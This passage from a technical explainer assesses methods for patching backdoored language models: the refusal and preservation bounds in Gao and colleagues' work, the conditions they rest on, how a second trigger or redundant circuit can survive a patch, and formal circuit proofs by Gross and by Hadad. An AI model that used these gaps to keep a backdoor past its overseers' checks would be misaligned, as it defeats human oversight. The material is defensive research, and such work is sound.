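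If ε₁ is 0.1, the average probability of refusal is at least 90%. But ten of the 300 harmful examples could still have a refusal probability of 5% each if the model almost certainly refused the rest. If ε₂ is 0.5 and m is 25, the next-token probabilities change by at most 0.1 on average. A change of that size at every token could alter most 25-token answers, since the chance that all 25 tokens stay the same could be as low as 0.9²⁵, or about 7%.

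The value of these bounds depends on several conditions:

| Condition | What depends on it | Can the owner check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The penalties are within the stated limits | Both bounds | Yes, by computing them for the final weights |
| No answer is shorter than m tokens | The preservation bound | Yes, by counting |
| The inserted trigger activates the backdoor | Whether the refusal bound says anything about the backdoor | Yes, by running the unpatched model on the examples |
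| The stored prompts and answers contain no poison | Whether the examples teach the right behaviour | Only partly; Gao and colleagues rely on public, independently vetted data |
| The attacker changed only the training data | Whether the method can find the trigger | No, if someone else trained the model |
| New prompts resemble the examples | Any conclusion about new prompts | No, and an attacker can make it false |

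Gao and colleagues don't assume the last condition, because their theorems concern only the examples. An owner who wants to predict behaviour on new prompts has to assume it or run a separate statistical test.

Even if the inserted trigger works, there may be another. Gao and colleagues tested a prompt with two independent triggers and patched the model twice, because a single round might find only the more prominent trigger. The refusal bound could hold after the first round while the other trigger still worked.

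Two of the penalties can also conflict. On harmful prompts without the trigger, the method rewards a fixed refusal sentence but also penalises any change in the token probabilities along that sentence. If the old model gave the sentence's first token a probability of 50% and the patched model gives it 99%, that token alone adds about 1.6 to the penalty for change. For a 25-token sentence, this raises the preservation bound to at least 0.18. Both bounds can be tight only if the old model was already likely to use nearly the same wording.

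Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats refusal as the right response to every harmful query, which may be wrong where harm depends on context. They also used language models to judge whether the attacks succeeded, without human verification.

### Proofs about internal circuits

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internal parts do, could identify the parts of a model that produce its refusals. The model's owner might then be able to prove that a patch does not change those parts.

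Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers and four per list, a brute-force proof has to run the network on nearly 17 million lists. A proof based on how the network compares numbers may need to check little more than the 4,096 possible pairs and bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

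*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a worst-case lower bound on its accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof. An owner could run the same program again after a patch, and if the old explanation still fits the new weights, the bound should stay high. But the bound is on average accuracy, so it would allow some negative flips.

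Gross and colleagues studied one-layer, attention-only transformers on a toy task. They identify the main obstacle as "compounding structureless errors", which are small deviations from the explanation of how the model works. Because these deviations follow no pattern, a proof must allow for them adding up in the worst possible way. A chatbot has far more layers in which such errors could add up.

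Later work proves statements about circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that seem to produce a behaviour. In this field, "patching" means testing a circuit rather than repairing the network. Researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with other values, such as zeros or averages, to see whether the circuit still works without the rest of the network.

Researchers usually check a circuit on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give the circuit and the full network the same input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs over a whole region of inputs. They find the circuit by starting with the full network and removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier proves that the difference stays within a set tolerance.

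| Image classifier | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time per sampled circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The procedure guarantees that all the proved circuits hold throughout the region, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The low percentages for sampled circuits suggest that it is risky to repair a model by editing a circuit found by sampling.

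Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes outside them. They prove that, on a set of reference inputs, no combination of outside activations that the full network can produce over a region of inputs changes the output by more than the tolerance.

Such a certificate could, in principle, guarantee a limit on how much a patch changes a network's behaviour. Suppose a network outputs c + 0.01·o, where c comes from the circuit and o comes from outside it and lies between 0 and 1. A patch that changes only how the network computes o can move the output by at most 0.01, as long as o stays in that range. If the patch raises o to 50, the output can move by 0.5. The owner would therefore have to prove that the patched network keeps o within the certified range.

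This would protect only behaviour the circuit accounts for. A network may also contain more than one circuit for the same behaviour. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network whose output equals one of its two inputs. One part alone computes that output, and so does a separate pair of parts. An owner who disables one circuit behind a harmful behaviour can't assume it was the only one.

Hadad and colleagues tested small vision networks and acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Their regions consist of small changes to an image's pixels, whereas certifying a refusal circuit in the same way would require a region that contains the rewordings of a harmful request.
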